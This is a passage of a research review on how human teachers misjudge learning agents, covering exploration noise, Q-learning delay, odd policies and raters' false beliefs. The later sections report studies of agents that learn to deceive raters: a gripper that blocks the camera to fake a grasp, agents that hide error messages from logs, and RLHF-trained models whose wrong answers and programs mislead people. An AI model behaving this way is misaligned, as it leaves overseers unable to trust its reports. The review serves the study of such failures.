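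None of these answers gives a gap in the strict sense, because the teachers never estimated the robot's accuracy. If a researcher converted the fine-tuned robot's last trust score to a percentage anyway, it would be 13, and the teachers would seem to underrate the robot's 25 percent accuracy by 12 points. Using the usability score of 59 instead, the same teachers would seem to overrate it by 34 points.

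The accuracy figures also depend on which objects the teachers chose to test, so they correspond to the seen score in the earlier formula, not to a test of the frozen policy on all the objects. Ayub and colleagues noticed that in later sessions many teachers of the fine-tuned robot tested more new objects than old ones, which hid some of the forgetting. Some teachers also used the name "cup" for several cups and mugs, which helped the robot remember that name. The study is therefore evidence that opinions follow large changes in what teachers see, but it doesn't show whether a teacher who tested only new objects would find out that the robot had forgotten the old ones.

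### A face detector with a known error rate

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) controlled the score much more tightly in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They prepared boxes by hand around human faces in 90 photos, with errors in 18 of the photos, and presented the boxes as an AI system's work. A total of 153 online workers saw the photos in three rounds of 30 and estimated the system's accuracy after each round.

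The system's accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent for some workers, stayed at 80 for others, and fell from 90 to 70 for the rest. About half the workers only marked each photo as right or wrong. The others also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections.

People could tell whether the system's accuracy was rising or falling. At the end they rated how the system had changed on a five-point scale, and the ratings for the improving and worsening systems were 1.95 standard deviations apart. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who used the improving system would give a more favourable rating than one who used the worsening system about 92 percent of the time. Correcting the errors made no significant difference to these ratings.

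Workers who corrected errors thought the system was less accurate than did workers who only judged it, whether or not it was improving. They also trusted it less (η² = 0.049). About 3.5 percent of the variation in how far people's estimates missed the true accuracy was associated with whether they had corrected errors (η² = 0.035). Both effects are modest, and much smaller than the effect of a real change in accuracy on perceived change (η² = 0.405).

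Trust did not differ significantly between the improving and worsening systems. Since everyone saw 18 errors in total, people may have based their trust on the whole session rather than on whether the system got better or worse. This is a good reason not to use a trust questionnaire to check whether teachers noticed improvement.

Ratings of the steady system's change were 1.37 standard deviations below those of the improving system but only 0.50 above those of the worsening one. If people had seen no change in the steady system, and were equally sensitive to rises and falls, its ratings would have been about halfway between the other two. One possible explanation is that many people thought it was getting worse.

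The comparison between correcting and judging was also confounded, because those who drew boxes did more work on each error and were the only ones who believed they were teaching the system. Either difference could have lowered their estimates.

### Ratings that drift while accuracy stays the same

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) fixed a face detector's accuracy at 80 percent in every round. Some people redrew the detector's boxes, and others only judged the photos. Within each group, some believed the system was updating from their feedback, and others believed their answers were going to researchers for quality control. Believing that the system was updating had no significant effect on any measure.

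Two further experiments used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that most influenced its decision. One group of readers gave no feedback that they thought would change the program. A second group corrected its decisions and rated how relevant the five words were, and a third did the same and also chose better words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the program learned from their feedback, but it never learned from anyone and was right 80 percent of the time in every round.

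| | Faces in photos | Textbook passages, same order for all | Textbook passages, order varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 students |
| Items per round | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Estimated accuracy from first to last round | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Variation that goes with the round (η²) | 0.022 | 0.166 | 0.045 |
| p-value for the effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | 0.050 | 0.389 | 0.422 |

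People thought a system whose performance stayed the same was getting worse when they looked at faces and better when they read textbook passages. This perceived change appeared across the feedback groups in all three experiments, so it did not depend on giving detailed corrections. Even readers who had no reason to think the program was learning believed it had improved.

The evidence that correcting errors lowers ratings is weaker here than in 2020. In the face experiment, people who redrew boxes rated the system's change more negatively than those who only judged photos (η² = 0.037). The difference in their accuracy estimates fell just short of significance (the reported F of 3.71 implies a p-value nearer 0.057 than 0.050), and their trust did not differ significantly. Honeycutt and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy,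 which fits their 2020 results better than the new ones. Two of the four groups in the new experiment reuse data from 2020, so the two experiments aren't independent. In the textbook experiments, more detailed feedback made no significant difference to estimated accuracy or trust.

Careless judgements of individual photos or passages are unlikely to explain the drift. The researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75 percent of the system's errors or fewer than 75 percent of its correct outputs. Someone who scored exactly 75 percent on both could still think the system was right only 65 percent of the time, because they would reject a quarter of its correct outputs and accept a quarter of its wrong ones. That could produce a sizeable gap, but the gap would stay the same from round to round unless the person's accuracy also changed.

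Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback is. Whether a face is in the box is a matter of fact, so the mistakes look obvious, and having to fix them makes them easier to remember. Which five words best identify a history textbook is partly a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks about those words may gradually accept the program's way of classifying and so believe that the program has improved.

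This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity on its own, and that the highlighted words also gave readers an explanation that the boxes did not. The tasks also differed in length and material. The percentage that people estimated was objective in both tasks, since every passage came from one subject or the other, so only the choice of words was open to opinion.

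The explanation also has to account for readers who never changed any words. It can if looking at the highlighted words was enough to shift their thinking, but then giving subjective feedback didn't cause the shift.

The order of the passages may also have contributed to the rise in estimates. The round accounted for 16.6 percent of the variation in estimates when every reader saw the passages in the same order, but only 4.5 percent when the order varied. Honeycutt and colleagues rightly conclude that the fixed order can't be the whole explanation, since estimates still rose without it. But easier or more persuasive passages towards the end could have made the first result larger. The comparison can't show whether they did, because the change from online workers to computer science students may also have affected the results.

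### What separates the two groups of results

The best-supported difference between studies where ratings and scores agree and those where they don't is whether performance really changed. The 2020 experiment varied performance within a single task, and people recognised the direction of change when errors went from nine to three per round or from three to nine. Performance also changed in the video study, where the robots improved from early training to success, and in the study of the fine-tuned object finder, which lost about half its accuracy. When scores stay the same, ratings can still rise or fall. A teacher who reports a dramatic improvement is therefore probably right that something improved, but one who reports that the learner is "getting a bit better" could easily be describing a learner that has stopped learning.

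Visible milestones probably help ratings match scores. A patch of dirt disappears when the robot cleans it, and a box either reaches the patient's side of the table or doesn't. With the face detector, people could easily see each mistake, but the photos showed no progress toward a goal, and people had to estimate a percentage from 30 separate results without counting them. Milestones can't be essential, though, because the students who taught household objects could see only whether each answer was right or wrong, and they still gave the robot that forgot lower ratings.

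Averaging over people may make the agreement in the video study look stronger than it was for any one viewer. It does not explain the disagreement, because Honeycutt and colleagues averaged their ratings too. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person but keeps shared errors. If the ratings of 107 people had each drifted at random, their average would hardly have moved, so the fall in the face experiment suggests that many of them shared a bias.

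Correcting a system's errors seems to affect how good people think it is more than whether they notice it changing. In the 2020 study, correcting errors lowered people's estimates of accuracy but left their sense of whether the system was getting better or worse about the same. The 2026 result on perceived change conflicts with this pattern, but only just reaches statistical significance. Many of the people who perceived a decline that hadn't happened had corrected nothing. In the household robot study, students could also reteach an object after a mistake, and their competence ratings of the two robots that remembered more did not drop much.

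The studies with real learning also had more visible progress and different kinds of teachers, so the effects of these differences are hard to separate. Showing viewers a cleaning robot that does not improve would separate real learning from visible progress, because viewers would still see the milestones while the return stayed flat. The same test also reveals ratings based on elapsed time.

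## Why a learner can look worse than it is

A teacher can conclude that a learner is getting nowhere even while it is improving. The learner may be making random moves to explore, or it may have improved in a part of the task that the teacher isn't watching. Its behaviour may be good but look strange. The teacher may also be wrong about the task or about what the learner can do.

People who watched the cleaning robot and the robot arm made mistakes that fit these explanations. Hilpert and colleagues describe three misreadings in the 816 written answers. Viewers mistook exploration for aimlessness, overlooked gradual improvement, and thought the robot had its priorities wrong. The paper gives examples of each but no counts, so it doesn't show how common these mistakes are.

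### Random moves

Suppose the robot has learned the best route to the exit, which takes 20 steps, and it picks one move in ten at random. With four possible moves, a random pick is the right one a quarter of the time, so the chance of a wrong step is 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075 and the chance of a right one is 0.925. The chance of at least one wrong step in an episode is

1 − 0.925²⁰ = 0.79

The robot makes a visible mistake in about 79 percent of its episodes even though it has learned the whole route. A teacher who watches five episodes has a 31 percent chance of seeing a mistake in every one. On a 40-step route, 96 percent of episodes would contain a mistake.

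Most of these mistakes do little harm. If the robot drifts one square off its route, it usually steps back, and the cleaning task has no penalty for lost time. Only a step into a vase carries a large penalty. If six of the 20 steps pass beside a vase, each with a 0.025 chance of a random step into it, the robot breaks a vase in roughly 14 percent of episodes. It collects the full return in the other 86 percent or so, but a teacher who counts only flawless runs would put its success rate at 21 percent.

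One viewer wrote that "The robot seems to be making its decisions randomly". In the simulated version of the task, about one move in ten is random. It is a mistake to conclude from this, as another viewer did, that "The robot is not learning here at all". In the original video study, Hilpert and colleagues noted that viewers seemed to see the learning as deliberate, much like human decision-making. Someone who expects every move to be deliberate will naturally mistake a random step for a bad decision.

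The remarks can't show how much exploration lowers a rating. Measuring that would require showing one group a policy with its random moves and another group the same policy without them, which Hilpert and colleagues did not do.

Exploratory mistakes are fairly easy to recognise because they are scattered. At this rate the robot makes a wrong move on about one visit in 13 to any square, and one particular wrong move on one visit in 40. If it turns into the same vase on three visits out of four, exploration is not the reason. The quickest check is to switch exploration off and watch again. Any mistakes that remain come from the policy, although early in training they may only mean that the robot has no estimates yet for that part of the room.

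### Learning that starts at the goal

Written as a formula, the cleaning robot's Q-learning update is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

Here the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount γ is 0.95, so a reward counts slightly less for each step the robot is away from it. Each update uses information from only one move ahead, so knowledge of the goal spreads backwards through the task by about one situation per successful episode.

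A robot in a corridor of five squares shows the effect. It starts in square 1 and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit in square 5. It can move left or right, but moving left in square 1 only bumps it against the wall. A teacher leads it straight to the exit four times. After each lesson, the teacher switches off learning and exploration and lets the robot try alone from square 1. When its estimates for left and right are equal, it picks at random.

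| Lessons so far | Estimate for moving right in square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Average steps to the exit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.19 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0266 | 0.271 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.00009 | 0.0033 | 0.0497 | 0.344 | 4 |

In the first lesson, the moves out of squares 1, 2 and 3 bring no reward and lead to squares where every estimate is still zero, so only the estimate for the last move rises. In the second lesson, the move out of square 3 leads to a square with an estimate of 0.1, so the estimate for that move rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. The estimate for the move out of square 1 doesn't rise until the fourth lesson.

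After three lessons, the robot's average attempt has fallen from 20 steps to 5, but its first move is still random. A teacher who judges it by that move will see no improvement. After the fourth lesson, it starts in the right direction every time. The change is abrupt even though the learning is steady, because the robot always takes the move with the highest estimate, even if the difference is only 0.00009. On a 20-step route, the first move would take 20 such lessons to change.

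Without a teacher to lead it, the robot must first find the exit by chance, which takes longer. But the value can spread several squares in one episode if the robot doubles back, and methods that update many steps together spread it even faster. The delay is worst for learners that update one step at a time and get their reward at the end.

Viewers' remarks about gradual learning fit this picture. One complained that "An accidental movement reached the goal". That may well be an accurate account of a first success, but the accident also gives the robot its first useful estimate. Another thought the robot clearly gained knowledge over three attempts and then lost it when it made another error. A single exploratory step would look the same as lost knowledge, so a remark like this can have more than one cause.

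In a simulation by Hilpert and colleagues, the robot's estimates changed substantially during the first 2,400 steps, before it visibly began collecting rewards faster. Reward levelled off from about step 2,500, but the estimates kept changing. In episodes where the robot already followed a fixed route, the largest changes moved back from the exit towards the start. This supports the mechanism, but no people took part, so it doesn't show what a teacher would have thought.

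Whether a teacher underrates the robot can also depend on what the teacher is rating. The score hardly moved in those first 2,400 steps, so a teacher who rated the robot's performance as poor would have agreed with the score, but one who thought it had learned little would have been too pessimistic. In the corridor, the score improves from the first lesson, so a teacher who watches only the start would underrate both the robot's performance and how much it learns.

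To check for this kind of delay, the teacher can start the learner at different distances from the goal. If the learner goes straight there from nearby squares but wanders from distant ones, and at later checkpoints it goes straight there from farther away, it is learning. If that distance stays the same over many successful episodes, something else is wrong.

### Good behaviour that looks strange

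In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Few professionals would have considered its move 37 in the second game, and commentators at first wondered if it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. This is only an illustration, since no teacher was scoring AlphaGo's progress, but it shows that even experts can doubt a good move that few people would choose.

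Learning from reward does not steer a system towards humanlike behaviour unless the reward function or the training data favours it. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing how people judge the result. It compared TD3, an established reinforcement learning method trained from scratch on each task, with a single model trained partly to imitate recordings of human movement. Each controlled a simulated human body. Fifty people watched paired videos of the two on 95 tasks, without knowing which was which. They judged separately whether each body had done the task and which one moved more like a person.

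A reward function defined 45 of the tasks, such as standing with one hand low and the other high. On these, the imitating model averaged 61 percent of TD3's return, but the raters judged the two successful about equally often. They found the imitating model more human-like in 83 percent of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4 percent.

TD3 therefore had no clear advantage in judged success, despite its higher return. Raters may have marked it down for its strange movements, or the extra return may have come from something they had no reason to value. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that many of their reward functions were underspecified. In a further test, they used a running reward that was given whenever the body moved faster than a set speed, in any posture, so a rater who didn't count a fast stumble as running would not be underrating the learner.

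The other 50 tasks are more informative, because each had a target pose that the body either reached or didn't. By computer measurement, TD3 reached the pose 98 percent of the time and the imitating model 48 percent. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the human verdicts showed a 6 percent improvement for the imitating model and an 11 percent drop for TD3, but they don't specify the baseline. If the changes are relative to the computed rates, people underrated TD3, which moved strangely, and overrated the imitating model, which moved naturally. That would be the effect this section describes. The main text also gives TD3 the higher success rate on these tasks, while the appendix gives it to the imitating model, perhaps because one refers to the computed rate and the other to the raters' verdicts. These results are too uncertain to support an estimate of the gap between perceived and measured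 success.

There is also some evidence that people can judge whether a model seems human-like separately from whether it succeeds at a task. The raters sometimes called the imitating model human-like on tasks they thought it had failed.

Other studies show that people notice and dislike odd movement, but they collected few other judgments. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), two controllers of a simulated body earned similar returns, and 46 people generally preferred the movements of the one that drew on recordings of humans. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) collected evaluators' reasons for such preferences, including one complaint that an agent "Hits too far from the nail and releases the hammer in an unnatural manner". It also reports that agents trained on reward alone often hesitated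 or wandered, which a teacher could easily mistake for a lack of skill. However, the evaluators ranked the agents by how human they looked, not by whether they completed the task.

A robot's nonverbal behaviour also influences how people judge it as a learner. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, 167 people imagined that they had taught a robot a physical task and then watched it practise. Its gaze, arm speed and pauses affected how confident and eager to learn it seemed. A teacher with no other evidence might treat confidence and eagerness as signs that the robot has learned the task, although they are not the same as having learned it.

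Behaviour that comes from training does not always put people off. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played four games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with one AI partner and four with another. Agents that scored better when paired with other programs did not necessarily get better teamwork ratings from people. But some agents that had learned the game for themselves were among the highest rated, and people preferred them to agents that followed hand-written rules.

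None of these studies asked teachers how much a learner had learned when it earned a high return but behaved strangely. There is good evidence that odd behaviour lowers ratings of naturalness, but only weak evidence that it lowers ratings of learning.

Something similar may explain why some viewers thought the cleaning robot had its priorities wrong. One wrote that "Avoiding furniture is clearly a primary goal", but that the robot got stuck when furniture was in the way. In the simulated task, the penalty for breaking a vase equals the reward for cleaning both patches of dirt, so it is sensible for the robot to learn to avoid obstacles before it learns to clean well, even if a person would start with the dirt. Another viewer said the robot was "just kinda doing stuff until something works". That describes trial and error fairly well, but Hilpert and colleagues read it as a sign that people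 underestimate the learning process.

Unlike exploratory mistakes, odd behavior that comes from the learner's policy continues when exploration is off. The learner does the same odd thing whenever it is in the same situation, and the result is good each time. The teacher can then rate the learner from its results alone, such as the dirt left, the vases broken and the time taken. If the rating rises, the learner's odd manner was lowering it. A teacher may still have good reason to count manner, for example to get a robot that doesn't frighten visitors.

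### False beliefs about the task

A route along the edge of a cliff looks efficient to people who think the ground is firm, but reckless to those who think it is icy. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) changed what people believed about the ground and measured how this affected their feedback.

The 211 participants, mostly students, helped to plan routes for an elf called Elfie, who had to cross a grid of 72 squares to reach a cookie without falling into any holes. The researchers computed the best routes by scoring each step as −1, the cookie as +10 and a hole as −100. Elfie can safely walk beside a hole on firm ground, but on slippery ground every square next to a hole carries a one-in-three chance of slipping into it. The expected loss is about 33 points, so a long detour is worthwhile.

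Each participant worked with maps that showed either dry grass or ice. Half, chosen at random, then read that the ground was stable, and the others read that it was extremely slippery. Everyone rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge and gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that interrupted a plan and forced a new one. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so her behavior could not change their beliefs about the ground. Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how close the resulting routes were to the best ones for slippery ground rather than firm ground.

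They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The part that passes through belief is the effect of the instruction on belief (a) multiplied by the effect of belief on feedback (b). All figures are in standard deviations, and a negative effect on feedback means less cautious feedback.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| a: effect of reading "safe" instead of "slippery" on the perceived risk of slipping | −1.326 | −0.918 |
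| b: effect of perceived risk on how cautious the feedback was | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| a × b: effect of the instruction through belief | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for a × b | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Effect of the instruction not explained by belief | −0.475 | −0.662 |

On the grass maps, people who read that the ground was safe gave less cautious feedback. Their belief that a slip was less likely accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of the difference, and other reasons accounted for 0.48. Beliefs about slipping explained about 56 percent of the total effect on grass and about 33 percent on ice. The average effect through these beliefs was −0.460, with an interval from −0.649 to −0.283.

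Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of map or among the three kinds of feedback. They conclude that switching from preferences to corrections, for example, would not get rid of the problem. That seems right as practical advice, although a study of this size could miss a moderate difference.

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions clearly caused the changes in belief and feedback. It is less certain that belief affected feedback, because cautious people may both expect a slip and prefer a careful route. The researchers reduced this problem by accounting for the beliefs and route-planning each person showed before the instruction. Some of the effect that belief doesn't explain may come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted, even though the instructions described the ground and did not recommend a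 route. The researchers also acknowledge that they told people something drastic and explicit, while real misconceptions are often subtler.

No one in this trial rated a learner, so it offers only indirect evidence about underrating. But it fairly clearly implies that a teacher who is wrong about the ground would underrate a good policy. A robot that has learned the short route looks reckless to a teacher who thinks firm ground is slippery, and one that has learned the proper detour looks timid or lost to a teacher who thinks slippery ground is firm.

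A teacher's belief that a robot will fail can also persist because it is never tested. Shaheen and colleagues note that a cautious teacher may stop the robot before every edge and so never see that it doesn't slip.

A researcher can check for a false belief by asking the teacher for predictions before showing any behaviour, such as how often the robot will slip if it walks along a certain path ten times. The researcher can then compare the answers with a simulation or a test run. If the teacher gives low ratings in the same places where the predictions were wrong, the false belief is the likely cause. The evidence is even clearer if a rating changes after the teacher learns a fact about the task without seeing any new behaviour.

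### False beliefs about the learner

A teacher can understand the task perfectly and still be wrong about the learner's abilities. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) show why this matters with a choice between two moves. The safe move earns nothing. The risky move leads to a position where the right next move gains as much as the wrong one loses. The risky move is better only if the learner will get that next move right more than half the time, so the teacher's preference depends on a guess about the learner that the clip doesn't show. A teacher who underrates a capable learner will prefer the safe move and teach the learner to avoid the risky one.

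Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge a move by what they believe this particular learner would do next. Standard methods for learning from preferences leave this belief out. Some assume that people add up the rewards in each clip, and others assume that people judge each move as if the learner would play perfectly afterwards.

To test whether beliefs about a self-driving car's ability affect preferences for how it drives, researchers divided people into three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The study started with 259 people, and attention checks and some random removals to even out the groups left 46 in each.

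People who saw the crash leaned more towards the cautious drives than people who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would give the more cautious answers about 66 percent of the time, not counting ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it is unclear whether the crash lowered people's confidence, the good driving raised it, or both.

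Dandekar and colleagues kept only the answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, to exclude careless ones. This is a weak point in the analysis, because a crash video might also change which answers people feel sure about, and the groups would then differ partly because of the filter. Participants' written comments do support the idea that their beliefs changed. The language model GPT-4 rated people's remarks about the skills the car needed as more negative after the crash video.

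A simulation in the same paper tested the effect of a teacher's false belief about how often the learner moves at random. The learner crossed a grid with cliffs, and a simulated teacher stated preferences based on that belief. When the learner made no random moves, training produced an average return of 7.92 if the teacher assumed none and 3.49 if the teacher assumed one in ten. A real teacher could make this mistake by watching a learner explore and assuming it will always move that way.

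In the simulation, a wrong assumption about the learner sometimes led to a better result than the correct one. A learner that made one random move in ten reached a return of 3.11 with a teacher who assumed it made none, but only 1.47 with a teacher who assumed the correct rate. Dandekar and colleagues claim only that the highest returns generally came from the most accurate beliefs.

When a teacher underrates a learner because of a false belief about it, the low opinion often exists before the learner has done anything. A researcher can check for this by asking the teacher to predict how many of the next 20 attempts will succeed, once before the teacher has seen the learner and again after a representative set of attempts. If the teacher predicts 5 at first and only 6 after watching the learner succeed in 14 of 20 attempts, the teacher is probably relying on an opinion formed elsewhere, perhaps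 from an earlier robot or an earlier version of this one.

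## Why a learner can look better than it is

A teacher's old opinion can keep a learner's rating down, but training can push it up. Training makes any behaviour that teachers approve of more common. They usually approve of skilful behaviour when they can see and check the result, but otherwise behaviour that only looks skilful gets just as much approval, and the ratings can rise while the measured score doesn't change.

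Suppose a language model answers half of its questions correctly, both before and after training. Teachers approve 80 percent of the correct answers and, at first, 40 percent of the wrong ones. If c is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that teachers approve, and f the false approval rate, then

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Before training, approval is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60 percent. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and f rises from 40 to 60 percent, approval rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 percent. Accuracy is still 50 percent, so the gap between approval and accuracy has doubled from 10 points to 20.

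A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell a rise in false approvals from real progress. If the false approval rate had stayed at 40 percent, accuracy would have had to rise from 50 to 75 percent to produce the same 70 percent approval.

The problem can also reinforce itself. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises the chance of approval by t − f, which is 40 points at the start but only 20 once the false approval rate reaches 60 percent. At 80 percent, teachers would approve right and wrong answers equally often, so training on their approval would no longer favour correct ones.

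### A grasp seen from one angle

A learner can look better than it is without intending to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from work with DeepMind, in which simulated robots learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour.

A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters judged from a flat picture and couldn't tell how far the gripper was from the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

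OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happened, so the case shows only that it can happen. The backflip was taught with the same method, but a clip of a backflip shows nearly everything a rater needs to judge it.

### What an empty log might hide

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of raters who see only part of what happened. In their account, the rater sees some observations, such as a log, and forms a belief about the events behind them. The rater then tends to choose the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. The learning method wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns the apparent return, which is the return that the rater would expect from the observations. An attempt's overestimation error is

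max(0, apparent return − true return)

and its underestimation error is the same with the two returns swapped.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic short. A successful installation is worth 10, and not attempting one is worth 0. A failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and one with the message hidden is worth −6, because the user then doesn't know anything went wrong. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success always appears in the log.

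An empty log means the agent either did nothing or hid a failure. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3.

| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |
| Tries and shows any errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 | 3 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5 |

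The best policy shows its errors, but a policy that hides them looks better to this rater, so training on the rater's choices produces an agent that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better than the best policy does and the rater overestimates it by more.

A more suspicious rater removes the incentive to hide errors. If the rater thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability p, hiding errors appears to be worth 5 − 3p, which is less than 3 once p is above two-thirds. When Lang and colleagues simulated the task with an artificial rater, the agent switched to showing errors exactly where their theory predicted.

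A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. If only one installation in ten succeeds, trying openly returns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.6 on average, so the agent should leave the software alone. But a rater who is 90 percent sure that an empty log hides a failure values that log at −5.4, which is lower than −2.6, so training favours trying anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real return to keep the rater from underestimating it.

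They prove that a policy that only appears best must show at least one of these faults when compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't appear so. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and it doesn't establish how large the fault will be. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would not be fooled, but real raters rarely know its behavior that well.

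Training sometimes works better when the learning method accounts for what the rater can and can't see. In four simulated tests where ordinary training failed, this approach produced the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. In that test, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how the rater valued each case.

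### Wrong answers that convinced people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far training can raise the false approval rate among real people, using two tasks with established answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the prepared tests, about 34 per problem.

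The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. They judged answers that the model gave before and after RLHF to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written each answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

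The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The other had learned from people's judgements of arguments about this kind of passage. The reward for programs depended on the two easiest prepared tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

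| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three conditions. The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both times, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

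The raters tried just as hard when they judged the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of the raters, depending on the condition, so a few gullible people weren't responsible for the increase. The programming result is the least certain, because it is based on ten people and is barely statistically significant.

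The raters' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model's arguments for a wrong answer were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent, and the invented evidence fitted the claim. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the prepared tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the prepared tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

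Checking whether the raters agreed would not have exposed the problem, because on the programming task their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the truth (0.49). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related concern that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and comparing them with one another won't remove it.

### The dispute about the training

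In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code behind this study and argue that much of the effect may come from flaws in the training. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not check whether the arguments they scored were true. The language model saw only about the first 480 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86 to 88 percent as lacking enough information to determine the answer. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

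A follow-up experiment repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, let it reason step by step, and gave both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. When the passages were cut again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full text.

Wen and colleagues defend their choices in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say popular training software often shortens texts, and many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

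The human results still hold after the critique. The raters had the whole passage, and they approved far more of the wrong answers after training. But the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. In the reading task, the learner usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so t − f was close to zero from the start and the learner could improve almost only by arguing more persuasively. The flaws in the programming task were milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

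Their evidence is also limited because they repeated only one of the three conditions and did not ask people to judge the new answers. A model that is right 72 percent of the time could still have a higher false approval rate than before if its wrong answers have become more convincing.

### Length

An answer's length is often easier to see than its correctness, and length affects even experts' judgments. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare documents for 30 legal tasks, written by a language model prompted to produce three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs, and the lawyers chose it 66.9 percent of the time.

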